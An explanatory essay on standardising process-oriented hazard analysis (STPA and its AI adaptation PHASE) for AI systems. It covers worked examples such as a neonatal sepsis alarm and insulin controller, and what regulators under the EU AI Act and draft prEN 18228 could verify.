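# Standardising process-oriented hazard analysis for AI systems, and what regulators would need to verify it

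## What hazard analysis is and what a standard could fix

Hazard analysis means working out how a system could cause harm before it does, and setting requirements to prevent that harm. Engineers have practised it since the 1940s, first on military equipment and later on spacecraft, nuclear power stations and passenger aircraft. Researchers have begun to apply it to AI, for instance in a guideline called PHASE, and European standards bodies are drafting a common risk management process for AI systems. Both efforts raise the questions of how much of the analysis a standard can specify in advance for every developer, and how much of it a regulator can confirm afterwards.

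### Loss, hazard, risk and constraint

*From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) introduces some of the basic terms with the example of a firm repairing the roof of a house, which can also illustrate the others. A loss is any outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as the death of a worker in this example or a breach of privacy elsewhere. A hazard is a state from which a loss can follow, such as someone working beside a steep, bare edge. That person may well finish the job unhurt on a dry, calm day but fall in rain or a strong gust. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity, so a bare edge six storeys up carries more risk than one just above a flower bed, even if workers slip equally often at both.

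A safety constraint is a requirement that prevents the hazard, here that nobody works near an edge without protection against falling. The firm may meet it with a fence, a net or a harness. The STPA Handbook (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to the method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis, advises analysts to leave that choice open at first, because naming a solution too early can keep them from seeing a better one. It also separates hazards from losses, because losses depend partly on conditions that engineers can't control. The engineers of a nuclear plant, for example, can control a leak but not the wind or the position of the nearest town, which affect how many people a leak would kill.

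Not everyone uses the words this way. The International Council for Harmonisation, which issues common guidelines for the drug industry, defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm" (ICH, 2023), a definition it takes from an international guide for standards writers. By that definition, the height of the roof is a hazard whether or not there is a fence. Two competent teams using different definitions could give a regulator lists of hazards for the same roof that have no entries in common.

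### The older methods and their critics

ICH's recognised tools include three long-established methods. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts ask how each part or step could fail and trace what the failure would do to the whole. In fault tree analysis, they start from a failure of the system and work back to its causes, using AND and OR to show which combinations would be enough to produce it. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team applies guide words such as "no", "more" or "part of" to quantities such as temperature, and asks what each departure from the design would lead to.

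All three direct attention to something that breaks or deviates from what was intended. Critics point to accidents in which neither happened. Leveson and Thomas describe the Mars Polar Lander, whose landing legs gave off a false signal as they unfolded. Engineers knew that such legs do this, but nobody had written it into the software requirements, so the software registered a landing and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the surface. In another case, a rental company had fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved with its engine off. On Washington State's car ferries, the motion of the ferry triggered the devices, and the disabled cars blocked the decks until tow trucks arrived, although no part of any car had failed.

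The same thing happened on a larger scale at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands, in 2014. Operators were warming up a reactor after a maintenance stop when its contents began to react and give off gas. A protection system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out. That also trapped the gas, and the reactor exploded. The protection devices worked as designed, as Leveson stresses in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), but the design was wrong.

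These cases show that such accidents happen, but there is little evidence on how often the older methods would miss them. The 2018 handbook says that STPA found everything the older methods found, and more, in every comparison made. Leveson is more careful in 2026, and concedes that there have been very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP. The one Leveson rates most highly concerns a fertiliser plant. An experienced HAZOP team recommended 436 actions before the plant opened, but missed a flaw in the valve logic that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, with less than half the time and no knowledge of the fire, found the flaw. The result is striking, but it comes from a single plant where a fire had already happened despite the HAZOP, so the comparison was almost certain to include a HAZOP miss.

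### STPA in four steps

STPA treats safety as a problem of control. Analysts ask who or what controls each process, and how that control could go wrong even when every part works. Leveson and Thomas work through the example of an airliner's automatic wheel brake, which is simple enough to follow from start to finish.

The first step defines the purpose of the analysis. Stakeholders name the losses they want to avoid, and the analysts draw a system boundary around what the designers can control. Then they list the hazards, usually no more than seven to ten, as states of the whole system. For example, the list could include "aircraft comes too close to other objects on the ground" but not "brake failure", which is a cause. The analysts note which losses each hazard could lead to and invert each hazard to get a first safety constraint.

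In the second step, analysts draw the control structure, a diagram of who directs what. A controller is a person, an organisation or a machine that issues commands, and the controlled process is whatever those commands act on. Feedback is the information the controller gets back about the process. The controller also needs a picture of the process's current state, which STPA calls the process model. A pilot's process model is a mental model, while a software controller's may be a few stored variables. In a braking system, the flight crew arms the brake controller, the brake controller commands the wheel brakes, and the wheel speed comes back as feedback. The brake controller is both a controller and a controlled process, because it commands the brakes and takes commands from the crew. Commands run down the page and feedback runs up. An arrow means only that a channel exists, and analysts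 are not to assume that commands are obeyed. Sometimes the diagram alone exposes a flaw, such as a controller without the feedback it would need to choose safely.

The third step takes each command and asks when it would be unsafe. There are four types of unsafe control action.

| Type | Example from the automatic brake | Constraint that follows |
|---|---|---|
| Not provided | The controller does not brake after landing, although the crew has armed it | It must brake during the landing roll whenever it is armed |
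| Provided | It brakes during a normal take-off | It must not brake during a normal take-off |
| Wrong time or order | It brakes too late after touchdown | It must brake within a set number of seconds |
| Wrong duration | It stops braking while the aircraft is still going too fast | It must keep braking down to taxiing speed |

In every row, the danger depends on the context, because designers would never have included a command that was dangerous in all circumstances. Leveson and Thomas call the four types provably complete, and treat braking too weakly or unevenly as a variety of the second. Their claim covers only the types, so an analyst using all four columns can still overlook a situation in which braking would be dangerous.

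In the fourth step, the analysts write loss scenarios, which explain how an unsafe control action could occur. For example, the controller might not brake after landing because it has lost power, its program contains an error, or its process model is wrong. On a wet runway, the wheels can slide over the water and turn too slowly, so the controller registers that the aircraft is still in the air. Other scenarios cover correct commands that have no effect because, for instance, a valve is stuck or a wire is loose. The analysts use each scenario to derive further constraints, design changes or tests, and they often revise earlier steps based on what they find.

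STPA does not use probabilities. It is a worst-case method, and the handbook tells analysts not to exclude an unsafe action because it seems unlikely or because a backup exists. The analysis produces a set of constraints and the reasons for them. A numerical estimate of the risk has to come from another method.

### What "process-oriented" means

Process-oriented Hazard Analysis for AI Systems (PHASE) covers the whole process of making and using an AI system, from data collection and model development to the system's use. Rismani and colleagues set these boundaries because developers decide which data to gather and which design to try, but have little control over what the model then learns. One of their cases is a program, under development in the Netherlands, that predicts sepsis in premature babies. The controllers in its diagrams include the data collection team and the manager of the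 hospital database, and one unsafe control action is the data team choosing the wrong clinical variables. If a hospital requires its physicians to use the program's alerts, the program moves up the diagram and becomes a controller too. Someone who tested only the model could measure how often it raises a false alarm, but would not learn whether doctors are free to ignore one.

US law uses a near-identical term, "process hazard analysis", for something else. *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, a federal rule for chemical plants in the eCFR (the online code of US regulations), requires employers to carry out this analysis. It defines a process as any activity involving a highly hazardous chemical, from manufacture to storage. Employers must analyse the hazards of that process, but they may choose HAZOP, FMEA, fault tree analysis, a checklist or an appropriate equivalent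 as the method.

A process-oriented analysis also differs from an audit of whether people followed a procedure. A hazard analyst starts from the system rather than the procedure and asks what could go wrong, including when everyone does as instructed. At Moerdijk the operators followed work instructions that were incorrect and incomplete, so a compliance audit would have found no fault with them on that point. The eCFR rule puts the two tasks in separate paragraphs, although its audit covers more than compliance, since employers must verify at least every three years that their procedures "are adequate and are being followed".

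### Six things a standard could fix

"Standardising hazard analysis" can mean any of six things, and a standard may settle some of them but not others.

1. Vocabulary: what counts as a loss, a hazard or a risk.
2. Steps: which activities the analysts carry out, and in what order.
3. Form of the record: which documents they leave behind, and which links connect the entries.
4. Lists of hazards: dangers that every analysis of a certain kind of system has to consider.
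5. Criteria for acceptable risk: how much risk may remain once the constraints are in place.
6. Competence and review: who may do the analysis, who looks it over, and how often someone repeats it.

STPA already has a standard for the first three. *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Standard for All Industries* (2025), from the engineering standards body SAE International, covers the terms, the steps and the documents an analysis should deliver. It followed SAE's *System Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) Recommended Practices for Evaluations of Safety-Critical Systems* (2023), which gives guidance on applying the method.

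The chemical rule in the eCFR leaves the steps of the analysis to the employer's chosen method but sets strict requirements for the team and the records. The team must include someone with experience of the particular process and someone who knows the method. A qualified team must renew the analysis at least every five years, and the employer must keep it for the life of the process. Every analysis must cover certain topics, including earlier incidents, the siting of the plant and human factors. The rule sets no level of risk that the analysis has to reach. The ICH guideline is looser still. It states that no tool suits every situation and allows informal methods where uncertainty, importance and complexity are low, though a firm may not use a lack of resources to justify choosing one.

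Lists of hazards let firms learn from each other's experience, and an inspector can check them quickly, but they go out of date. According to guidance annexed to the eCFR rule, a checklist works well for a stable process but may miss the most recent changes. This is a problem for software that developers keep retraining.

A standard could specify every step and form of a hazard analysis without settling what risk is acceptable, because engineering alone cannot supply those criteria. The losses that Rismani and colleagues list for an image generator include loss of creativity and loss of diversity. It is hard to see what a threshold for either would look like, or who would have the standing to set it.

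The sixth item is important despite coming last. Rebstock (2022), in *Hazard Analysis*, a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), calls the team's training, skill and commitment "of paramount importance", because nobody can prove objectively that an analysis is correct. Reviewers need to be competent too, but Rebstock found plenty of guidance on how to perform a hazard analysis and little on how to judge one, apart from the NRC's 2015 *Technical Basis to Review Hazard Analysis of Digital Safety Systems*.

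### Four things a regulator could check

An inspector visiting the roof would need to find out four things, and a good answer to one would not guarantee a good answer to the next.

Conformity means that the firm carried out and recorded its analysis as the standard requires. The inspector can check much of this from the file, including whether each hazard is linked to a loss and whether each unsafe control action is recorded with its context and a constraint that addresses it.

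Adequacy means that the analysis found the hazards that matter and set constraints that control them. A file can be in perfect order and still omit a rotten skylight in the middle of the roof. Rebstock writes that a reviewer can show that a statement is wrong, "but proof that nothing is missing can be elusive". The analysis at Moerdijk had such a gap. Designers and operators believed that the fluid used to warm the reactor could not react with the catalyst. Tests had once shown this, but the catalyst's composition had changed since then and nobody had repeated them. According to Leveson, the Dutch inspectors checked at their annual visits that the right documented procedures existed and did a few spot checks on their use. They also overlooked departures from Shell's own safety management system, so they checked even conformity only partially.

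The NRC's definition of hazard analysis, which Rebstock adopts, covers writing the constraints but not implementing them or verifying that they have been implemented. A regulator who wants that assurance has to require it separately. The eCFR rule does this through a safety review before start-up, which for a new plant must confirm that the employer has resolved or implemented the analysis's recommendations.

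Finally, the inspector can ask whether harm in use is low, for example whether anyone has fallen. This comes closest to what the public cares about, but the answer arrives late, and a record without serious harm can mislead. The changed catalyst had already caused similar incidents at other Shell plants, where special conditions happened to prevent an explosion. Failures are easier to interpret. Leveson and Thomas recount that the maker of a lithium-ion battery for airliners had calculated that its cells would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but in 2013 two of the batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

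## The case for one adapted method for all AI systems

A single method of hazard analysis for all AI systems would greatly reduce how much developers and regulators have to translate between methods. An inspector who could read the hazard analysis record of a hospital's warning program could also read that of an image generator, because both would use the same terms and steps. This only helps if one method can find the hazards of both. To investigate this, Rismani, Dobbe and Moon applied STPA to three very different AI systems, noted what they had to change, and developed the PHASE guideline from that work.

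The argument starts from the premise that harm from AI systems often comes from how datasets, models and user interfaces fit together, or from how a company organises its work, whereas analysts mostly examine each component on its own. For example, an image filter may work as its designers intended and still block harmless prompts because another team reused it with the old threshold in a product for artists. STPA's terms are abstract enough to show this in one diagram, since a controller can be a team, a neural network or a doctor. Analysts can then trace a harm back to whoever could have prevented it, which staff responsible for AI ethics complain they have no systematic way to do.

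### Three systems and nine diagrams

The first system is the Dutch sepsis program, which uses linear regression, a formula that gives each measurement a weight and adds up the results. The second, under development in Canada, sets insulin doses for people with diabetes. It uses reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and learns which earn the highest score under a reward function written by its developers. The third is a family of tools that film-makers use to draft storyboards by turning written prompts into images. The systems also differ in how much control people have. A doctor decides how to respond to a sepsis alarm, whereas the insulin controller doses the patient without human approval.

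| Case | Sources of information | Three system boundaries | Unsafe control actions found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis warning | A published article and conversations with two people who built the program | Data collection; model development; clinical use | 9, 12 and 12 |
| Insulin controller | Regular meetings with two reinforcement learning researchers | Operation in an artificial pancreas; design of the model; patient care | 17 for operation alone |
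| Storyboard images | Eight interviews and a workshop with 15 participants, including developers and artists | Data processing; combining the models into a product; use by a film-maker | 22, 16 and 9 |

The lead author carried out all three analyses and drew one control structure per boundary, nine in total. Co-authors reviewed the results, and the lead author compared them with published research and expert views. Each boundary in the image case took 10 to 12 hours, so a full analysis of such a tool would take about a working week, excluding interviews.

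The lead author then turned the lessons into a guideline for people with no training in system safety. Four graduate students tried an early draft, and the team revised it further after using it in a course and several workshops. The pilot helped make the instructions clearer, but it is not evidence that a newcomer who follows them will find the hazards an expert would.

### What changed and what carried over

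The changes are smaller than a new name suggests. Much of the first step worked without difficulty, but the losses identified went well beyond death, injury and damage. Rismani and colleagues sort them into three classes. For the insulin controller, the safety-critical loss is the patient's life or health, the performance-related losses are money and efficiency, and the sociotechnical loss is quality of life, including the patient's autonomy. Engineers may not think of the last class unprompted, so the guideline refers them to published lists of algorithmic harms, to regulations and to the values of the people affected. In *E-LENS*, Zhou and Chen (2025) independently took a similar approach. They used STPA, with losses such as a loss of fairness, to build a structured argument that a program for shortlisting job applicants is ethically acceptable.

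Including development matters more, because STPA analysts seldom do so on their own. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Dong and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 31 studies that applied STPA to systems with machine learning, most often self-driving vehicles. Its table of the studies lists only two that modelled the development process. The other 29 modelled only the system in operation, although a machine-learning failure may originate in the data or the training. This gap is the best argument for adapting STPA, since SAE's standard for all industries already covers the general terms and steps.

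The second step, drawing the control structure, also carried over, provided that analysts let a component change roles. In the diagram of the artificial pancreas, the insulin controller commands the pump. In the diagram of its design, the developer controls that same software. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) gives AI the same double role in prompts that help analysts work out how people could lose control of a system. The pancreas diagram also exposes a gap, because the patient controls nothing in it and has no direct feedback path to the pump or the software, only a sensor that reads the patient's glucose level. A regulator might well ask how a patient who felt faint could stop the next dose.

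For the third step, Rismani and colleagues keep STPA's four types of unsafe control action but also sort the actions by origin. Functional ones arise when a controller malfunctions, such as an insulin pump that can't release enough insulin. Others come from bad design decisions or misuse, for example when a developer sets a filter so loosely that it lets harmful prompts through. The rest come from poor communication. In the image case, the team that reviews ethical risks could send its requirements for the training data too late, or not at all.

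However, this sorting blurs the useful distinction between unsafe actions and their causes. STPA leaves causes to its fourth step, but a malfunction or a late message is already a cause. Two teams using PHASE could record the same problem under different steps, and an inspector comparing their files would have to notice that the entries match.

The fourth step, writing loss scenarios, needed the least change. Rismani and colleagues call the original process highly effective, and their scenarios range from broken sensors to a doctor misunderstanding what an alarm means. But an AI system's behaviour may change after release. The guideline warns that a model's commands can shift over time, and that generative systems may develop capabilities that amount to new control actions. Analysts should therefore update the analysis, especially when the control structure changes. For instance, if retraining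 alters when the sepsis alarm sounds, they need to review every loss scenario that involves the alarm.

Rismani and colleagues count this ability to follow a changing system among the main benefits of PHASE, but they could not test it in their cases. The sepsis program ran in shadow mode, meaning it made predictions that no clinician acted on. The insulin controller was still a research project, and the image case described image tools in general rather than one product over time.

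### From loss to constraint in the sepsis case

Late-onset sepsis is an infection that babies pick up from their surroundings after the first week of life. Its symptoms resemble those of other conditions, and laboratory tests such as blood cultures often confirm it only when it is well advanced. Doctors therefore tend to give antibiotics on suspicion, which can harm babies who don't need them. The program should alert doctors before they would suspect anything.

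The loss is a baby's death or injury, and one hazard that could lead to it is that the physician diagnoses sepsis too late. In the control structure for clinical use, the program sends alarms to the physician, who orders blood cultures from the laboratory and prescribes treatment. One unsafe control action is that the physician does not order a blood culture when the baby is developing sepsis. The cause could lie in any of three places.

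Rismani and colleagues list as a hazard a training dataset with features that exist only because a physician already suspected sepsis. For example, a hospital's records might include a test that doctors order only when they suspect sepsis. A model trained on those records would partly learn to detect doctors' suspicion. It would score well on past cases, where the test results are on file, but fail to raise the alarm in the hours before anyone suspects sepsis, when the alarm is useful.

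The model could also be poor even if the data are sound. Developers may tune it for overall accuracy at the expense of early detection. If sepsis followed only 2 in every 100 readings, a model that never raised the alarm would be right 98 per cent of the time.

Or the model could work while the clinician misunderstands it. A doctor may take the absence of an alarm as a sign that the baby is well. After too many false alarms, staff may ignore the alerts or switch them off. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* uses STPA to examine similar problems in software that helps doctors reach a diagnosis, including misleading explanations and automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine over one's own judgement.

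The PHASE guideline ends with the loss scenarios and leaves detailed safety constraints to a later stage. The constraints in this table are therefore illustrations and do not come from Rismani and colleagues.

| Location of the cause | Loss scenario | Illustrative constraint | Who must meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | The data team included variables that exist only because a physician suspected sepsis | The training data must exclude every variable that the hospital records only after suspicion arises | The data team, with a physician checking the list |
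| Model | The developers tuned the model for overall accuracy | The model must detect a set share of cases a set number of hours before clinical suspicion | The model developers |
| Clinician's understanding | The physician took silence as a sign of health | Physicians must order tests on their own judgement even without an alarm, and training must cover the cases the program misses | The hospital |

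All three constraints come from the same unsafe control action and the same loss, but they apply to different people. Testing the model on past records would address only the second constraint, and could make a model with the first flaw look excellent.

### Other teams and their versions

Other teams have also found STPA useful for AI, but they have not settled on one version. Qi and colleagues found that 17 of the 31 studies modified the method. Some analysts combined it with fault trees or other older techniques, while others created variants for security or privacy. The names are also confusing, because RL-STPA is a version of STPA for reinforcement learning systems, whereas STPA-RL uses reinforcement learning to help analysts find loss scenarios. This variation is a reasonable argument for agreeing on one version, but it may also mean that different systems need different ones.

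The versions differ on whether analysts should look inside the model. Rismani and colleagues are wary of doing so, since developers do not control what a model learns. Qi and colleagues propose DeepSTPA, in which analysts model the stages of development and the individual layers of a neural network to locate the cause of a failure more precisely. They compared it with ordinary STPA on an automatic emergency brake, mainly on how much more of the system the new diagrams covered. More control actions in a diagram will usually yield more unsafe ones, but a regulator cannot tell from the larger number whether the extra ones matter.

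Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) depart further from the original method in *RL-STPA*. They kept the first step but replaced the control structure, because a drone that learned to fly by trial and error has no separate modules for steering or avoiding trees. In its place, they divided the flight into three phases, which were take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing. They then looked for loss scenarios by simulating flights with different obstacles and winds. In the obstacle test with a single tree, the drone succeeded in all 20 flights in still air, but in 55 per cent of flights at a wind speed of 9 metres per second and 40 per cent at 18.

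In the PHASE analysis of the insulin controller, by contrast, the learned software is one box that issues two commands, the size of a dose and its timing. The analysts identified seven loss scenarios, including a faulty sensor and a badly designed reward function. Both approaches seem reasonable for their systems, because a dose is a distinct command that an analyst can examine in a table, while a drone makes a continuous stream of small corrections. But a standard that prescribed the PHASE version of the second step would rule out the approach Senczyszyn and colleagues took, and one that prescribed their version would be of little use for a sepsis alarm.

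The drone study also shows why experiments do not remove the need for judgement. Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with winds of up to 4.5 metres per second. At that speed, it failed in one flight out of 20. Even 20 flights without a failure would be statistically compatible with a true failure rate of almost 14 per cent. In still air, the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the required 25 centimetres, which the team lists as a hazard, though no collision followed. The team responded by adding training in wind and a penalty for flying too close, but has yet to publish the results.

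The strongest independent support for looking beyond the model comes from the Aerospace Corporation, a US non-profit that advises on space programmes. In *Application of STPA to the Mission Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*, Crombie and Byrne (2023) analysed a program that reads managers' weekly reports and flags risks that could affect several customers. One hazard they identified is that managers leave bad news out of the reports. Improving the model would not fix this, and the constraint they derived concerns the guidance to managers. They drew 13 control structures, found 69 loss scenarios behind unsafe control actions and 86 other loss scenarios, and derived more than 100 measures from them. The same team applied the method with a different scope in a second analysis, of a system that looks for faint objects in infrared images, where they concentrated on technical faults and paid less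 attention to development.

Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, continue from where PHASE stops. In their example, an AI agent resolves clashes in a user's calendar and emails the other participants. When the user books an appointment at a clinic for sexually transmitted diseases, the agent moves a work meeting and tells the colleagues why. As in PHASE, the analysts list what stakeholders value and turn each value into a loss, here a loss of privacy. They then write a requirement and translate it into a rule that software can enforce, which is that no email may contain data private to anyone but its recipient. An automated search of a formal model of the agent quickly found leaks when there were no such rules, but once they were added it found none in sequences up to a fixed length. This result is much firmer than a list of loss scenarios,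 although it depends on private data being labelled correctly. Doshi and colleagues also deliberately chose a narrow agent, because they consider it difficult to state precise safety requirements for a general-purpose one.

### How far the claim of generality goes

Three cases are a small basis for a method meant to cover all AI systems. They span very different techniques and settings, but the same person led every analysis, so that person's skill may explain part of the success. Rismani and colleagues did the work between September 2022 and December 2023, and none of the systems was an agent that pursues goals with its own tools. They argue that PHASE would still be useful for agents because it maps where people have control and where they don't. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) lists PHASE among recent applications of STPA to the most advanced AI,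 and derives a constraint that safeguards must always match the actual capabilities of the deployed model. Barrett and colleagues are more cautious. They restrict their prompts to a simple control loop in operation and defer work on systems that have several agents or modify themselves.

It is also unclear how much of the success is due to STPA in particular. Rismani, Delos Santos and Moon (2023) applied both STPA and FMEA to image generators in an earlier study, *Beyond the ML Model*, and found that both could uncover social and ethical risks. The PHASE guideline reports that STPA was more structured and better at finding hazards that arise from a company's way of working. Those advantages are a reason to prefer STPA, but not to forbid FMEA.

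Some relationships fit badly into a diagram of commands and feedback, as Rismani and colleagues acknowledge for joint decisions and social influence. In the sepsis case, for example, the analysts' loss scenarios for data collection include a team that did not consult physicians about which data to use. Yet physicians do not appear in the control structure for data collection, and PHASE treats collaboration as an exchange of information rather than a control action, so the third step would not identify this problem. The analysts seem to have found it because they knew how such projects go wrong, and others following the same steps might miss it.

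Rismani and colleagues concede that the analysts' values also shape the result. They recommend listing four to six losses and no more than ten, so someone has to decide what to leave out. The guideline's running example is COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, and the four losses listed for it include damage to the reputation of the company that made it. In the sepsis record, an unbalanced training dataset is linked to loss of life, but a dataset that is too small is linked only to loss of time and quality. Another analyst could reasonably say that a model trained on too few babies might also lead to a death.

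PHASE also requires adequate expertise and time, according to Rismani and colleagues, who recommend an interdisciplinary team. Their figure of 10 to 12 hours per boundary seems modest next to some hospital analyses. In *Systems‐theoretic process analysis of a CT‐guided online adaptive radiation therapy system*, seven specialists examined a single radiotherapy system in a study that ran from before the first treatment through the first year. By contrast, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) notes that people who build products with machine learning seldom try to anticipate hazards.

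*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) identifies the cost of STPA, rather than its value, as the main obstacle to wider adoption. Language models could reduce that cost by doing some of the work. But the paper also reports that applying STPA to a hazard analysis tool with a built-in language model revealed new hazards in the tool itself. For instance, the tool could fail to log a call to the model, or someone could steer the analysis by tampering with the description of the system.

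Rismani and colleagues say industry standards for "what a quality PHASE should look like" are imperative, and offer their worked example as a starting point. They do not claim that following their steps guarantees a good analysis. They suggest that standards organisations could set out best practice for hazard analysis, which lawmakers could refer to in rules for certain AI products. They warn that without such safeguards, a company could use a poor analysis to justify an unsafe design or falsely reassure outsiders.

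In their own record, one of the hazards for the sepsis data should describe a dataset that breaks privacy rules, but the word "not" is missing, so the entry describes a dataset that complies with them. Inverting this entry, as STPA prescribes, would produce a constraint requiring the hospital to break the rules. An inspector who checked only the format would still pass the entry, because it has a number and links to the right losses.

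## The case for a common risk management process with a free choice of method

A standard can specify what every analysis must deliver and leave the technique to the analysts, so it does not have to choose between rival versions of STPA. The US rule for chemical plants takes much the same approach. European standards bodies are attempting this for AI in CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft numbered prEN 18228. CEN and CENELEC are private associations whose members are the national standards bodies of 34 countries. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, wrote the draft at the request of the European Commission. The draft specifies terms, principles and a process, but not a technique such as STPA or FMEA. Its introduction says that other standards or regulations can require specific methods for a particular system.

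This arrangement suits a law that covers very different products. Senczyszyn and colleagues could keep using flight simulations, and the sepsis analysts could keep using control structures, provided that both delivered the same kinds of result. Firms that already analyse hazards under other rules would not have to start again with an unfamiliar method. Techniques also change faster than standards. The Commission first asked for AI standards in May 2023, before Rismani and colleagues had published PHASE, and the risk management standard is still a draft in December 2026. If the committee had prescribed a technique at the outset, it might already look dated by the time anyone had to use it.

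### Article 9 and the presumption of conformity

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of high-risk systems. A provider is whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. High-risk systems include those used for purposes the Act lists, such as recruitment, and those in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices.

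Article 9 obliges these providers to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them, and take measures until the remaining risk is acceptable. They must also consider foreseeable misuse and whatever they learn after release. The article does not specify a technique or a numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

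Providers can work out for themselves how to comply, but following a harmonised standard is easier. The standards bodies draft it, and the Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The law then automatically presumes that providers who rely on the standard comply, as the Commission explained in a 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman. This presumption of conformity extends only to the legal requirements that the standard covers, and a draft does not confer it. If the Commission cites prEN 18228, a provider will be able to choose its own technique and still benefit from the presumption. The case for a free choice therefore depends on how tightly the standard defines everything else.

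### From hazard to harm

The draft's definitions, reproduced on iTeh Standards' catalogue page *AI Risk Management*, link hazards to harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm, as in the drug industry's guideline. A hazardous situation is one in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, and a risk scenario connects the hazard to that situation. Harm means damage to someone's health or interference with a fundamental right. The table applies these definitions to two examples that are not from the draft, the roof and a program that ranks job applicants.

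| Link | Roof repair | Ranking job applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The height of the roof | The model gives lower scores to people with gaps in their employment |
| Risk scenario | The firm sends a worker up before fitting a fence | An employer automatically rejects everyone below a certain score |
| Hazardous situation | The worker is beside the bare edge | A woman who took a long maternity leave applies |
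| Harm | The worker falls | She loses the chance of an interview because of her leave |

The worker beside the edge would be a hazard in STPA but is a hazardous situation in the draft. Analysts putting a PHASE record into a European file would therefore have to relabel many entries. They would also have to leave some out, because the draft counts damage to property or the environment as harm only where it can affect people's health or rights. Damage to the reputation of the company behind COMPAS, one of the losses in PHASE's running example, would not qualify.

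When providers estimate a risk, the probability of harm includes people's exposure to the hazardous situation and their chances of avoiding or limiting the harm. An employer could therefore lower the risk without changing the model, by having recruiters reread every rejected application. This makes the draft more similar to PHASE than its product safety vocabulary suggests, because in both approaches the people around the model affect the result.

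### The process in order

The process begins with criteria for acceptable risk. Management needs a policy for setting them, and the draft has separate procedures for individual residual risks (those that remain after control measures) and for all of them together. For the recruitment program, one criterion might be that equally qualified men and women must have the same chance of an interview, within a stated margin. A risk management plan comes next, along with a risk management file, the set of documents that the whole process produces.

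The provider then describes the intended purpose, which includes what its advertisements and sales staff promise as well as what the manual permits. A company that sells its program as a replacement for recruiters could not then analyse it only as an aid to them. Foreseeable misuse can be deliberate or accidental and can involve other AI systems. For example, applicants might use a chatbot to fill their CVs with phrases that the program scores highly, or an employer might use the program to decide whom to dismiss.

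The provider then examines the system's characteristics and identifies the hazards, risk scenarios and hazardous situations. STPA, FMEA or another technique would mostly be used at this stage. An informative annex lists examples of hazards, but providers do not have to go through it. The draft also defines vulnerable groups broadly. They include everyone under 18 and can include people who depend on an AI system's decisions for their livelihood, which would describe many job applicants.

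In the estimation stage, the provider judges how probable and how severe each harm is. Severity does not have to be a number. In the evaluation stage, the provider compares the estimates with the criteria it set at the start.

The draft next covers testing, for which the provider writes a plan that goes into the file. Article 9 requires the provider to define the metrics and thresholds beforehand. The draft also allows the provider to test the system in real conditions, with participants' informed consent where necessary. For example, the recruitment program could score applicants for real vacancies while human recruiters decided without seeing the scores, and the provider could then compare the scores with the recruiters' decisions.

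Risk control follows a hierarchy. Under Article 9, the provider must first remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add safeguards against those it cannot eliminate. It must also inform and, where appropriate, train the organisations that use the system. A warning in the manual about employment gaps would not be enough if the developers could retrain the model to ignore such gaps. The provider then verifies the measures, evaluates the residual risks and checks that the controls are complete. The corresponding clause in the medical device standard ISO 14971 covers only the hazardous situations that the manufacturer has identified, so a check of that kind cannot reveal one that everybody missed.

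Overall residual risk is evaluated after the individual risks because small risks can add up. If the program slightly disadvantages older applicants, disabled applicants and mothers, each within the permitted margin, a disabled mother of 55 might face all three disadvantages at once.

Finally, the provider reviews the whole process and keeps collecting information before and after release. If complaints or new data show that an estimate was wrong, the provider has to act. The draft's introduction describes risk management as continuous and iterative, so the provider should keep updating the file for as long as the system is in use.

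### Risks to people and risks to the company

Many companies already manage risk using ISO 31000, a general guideline that defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The objectives are the organisation's own, and the effect can be good or bad. The draft takes the approach of product safety law instead, and its scope excludes risks faced by organisations. The maker of the recruitment program, for example, may face few lawsuits because rejected applicants seldom learn why they failed, and insurance could cover most of the cost. The risk to the company would then be small, although the applicants would be no better off.

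ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, describes a management system for companies that develop or use AI. Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers to have a quality management system. The Commission concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 was unsuitable for meeting this requirement because its concept of risk and overall objective differed fundamentally from the Act's. Certification under the standard does not bring a presumption of conformity with the Act.

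JTC 21 therefore wrote a separate standard, EN 18286, for Article 17. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* points out that "quality" here means compliance with the Act, which surprises many people used to other quality standards. Article 17 requires the quality management system to incorporate the risk management system of Article 9, so EN 18286 and prEN 18228 fit together. CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a catalogue page with an extract from the October 2025 draft of EN 18286, lists clauses on responsibilities, competence, suppliers, changes to the system and serious incidents. These arrangements determine who carries out the risk analysis and what prompts them to revise it, whereas prEN 18228 describes the analysis itself.

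### Where the standards stand in December 2026

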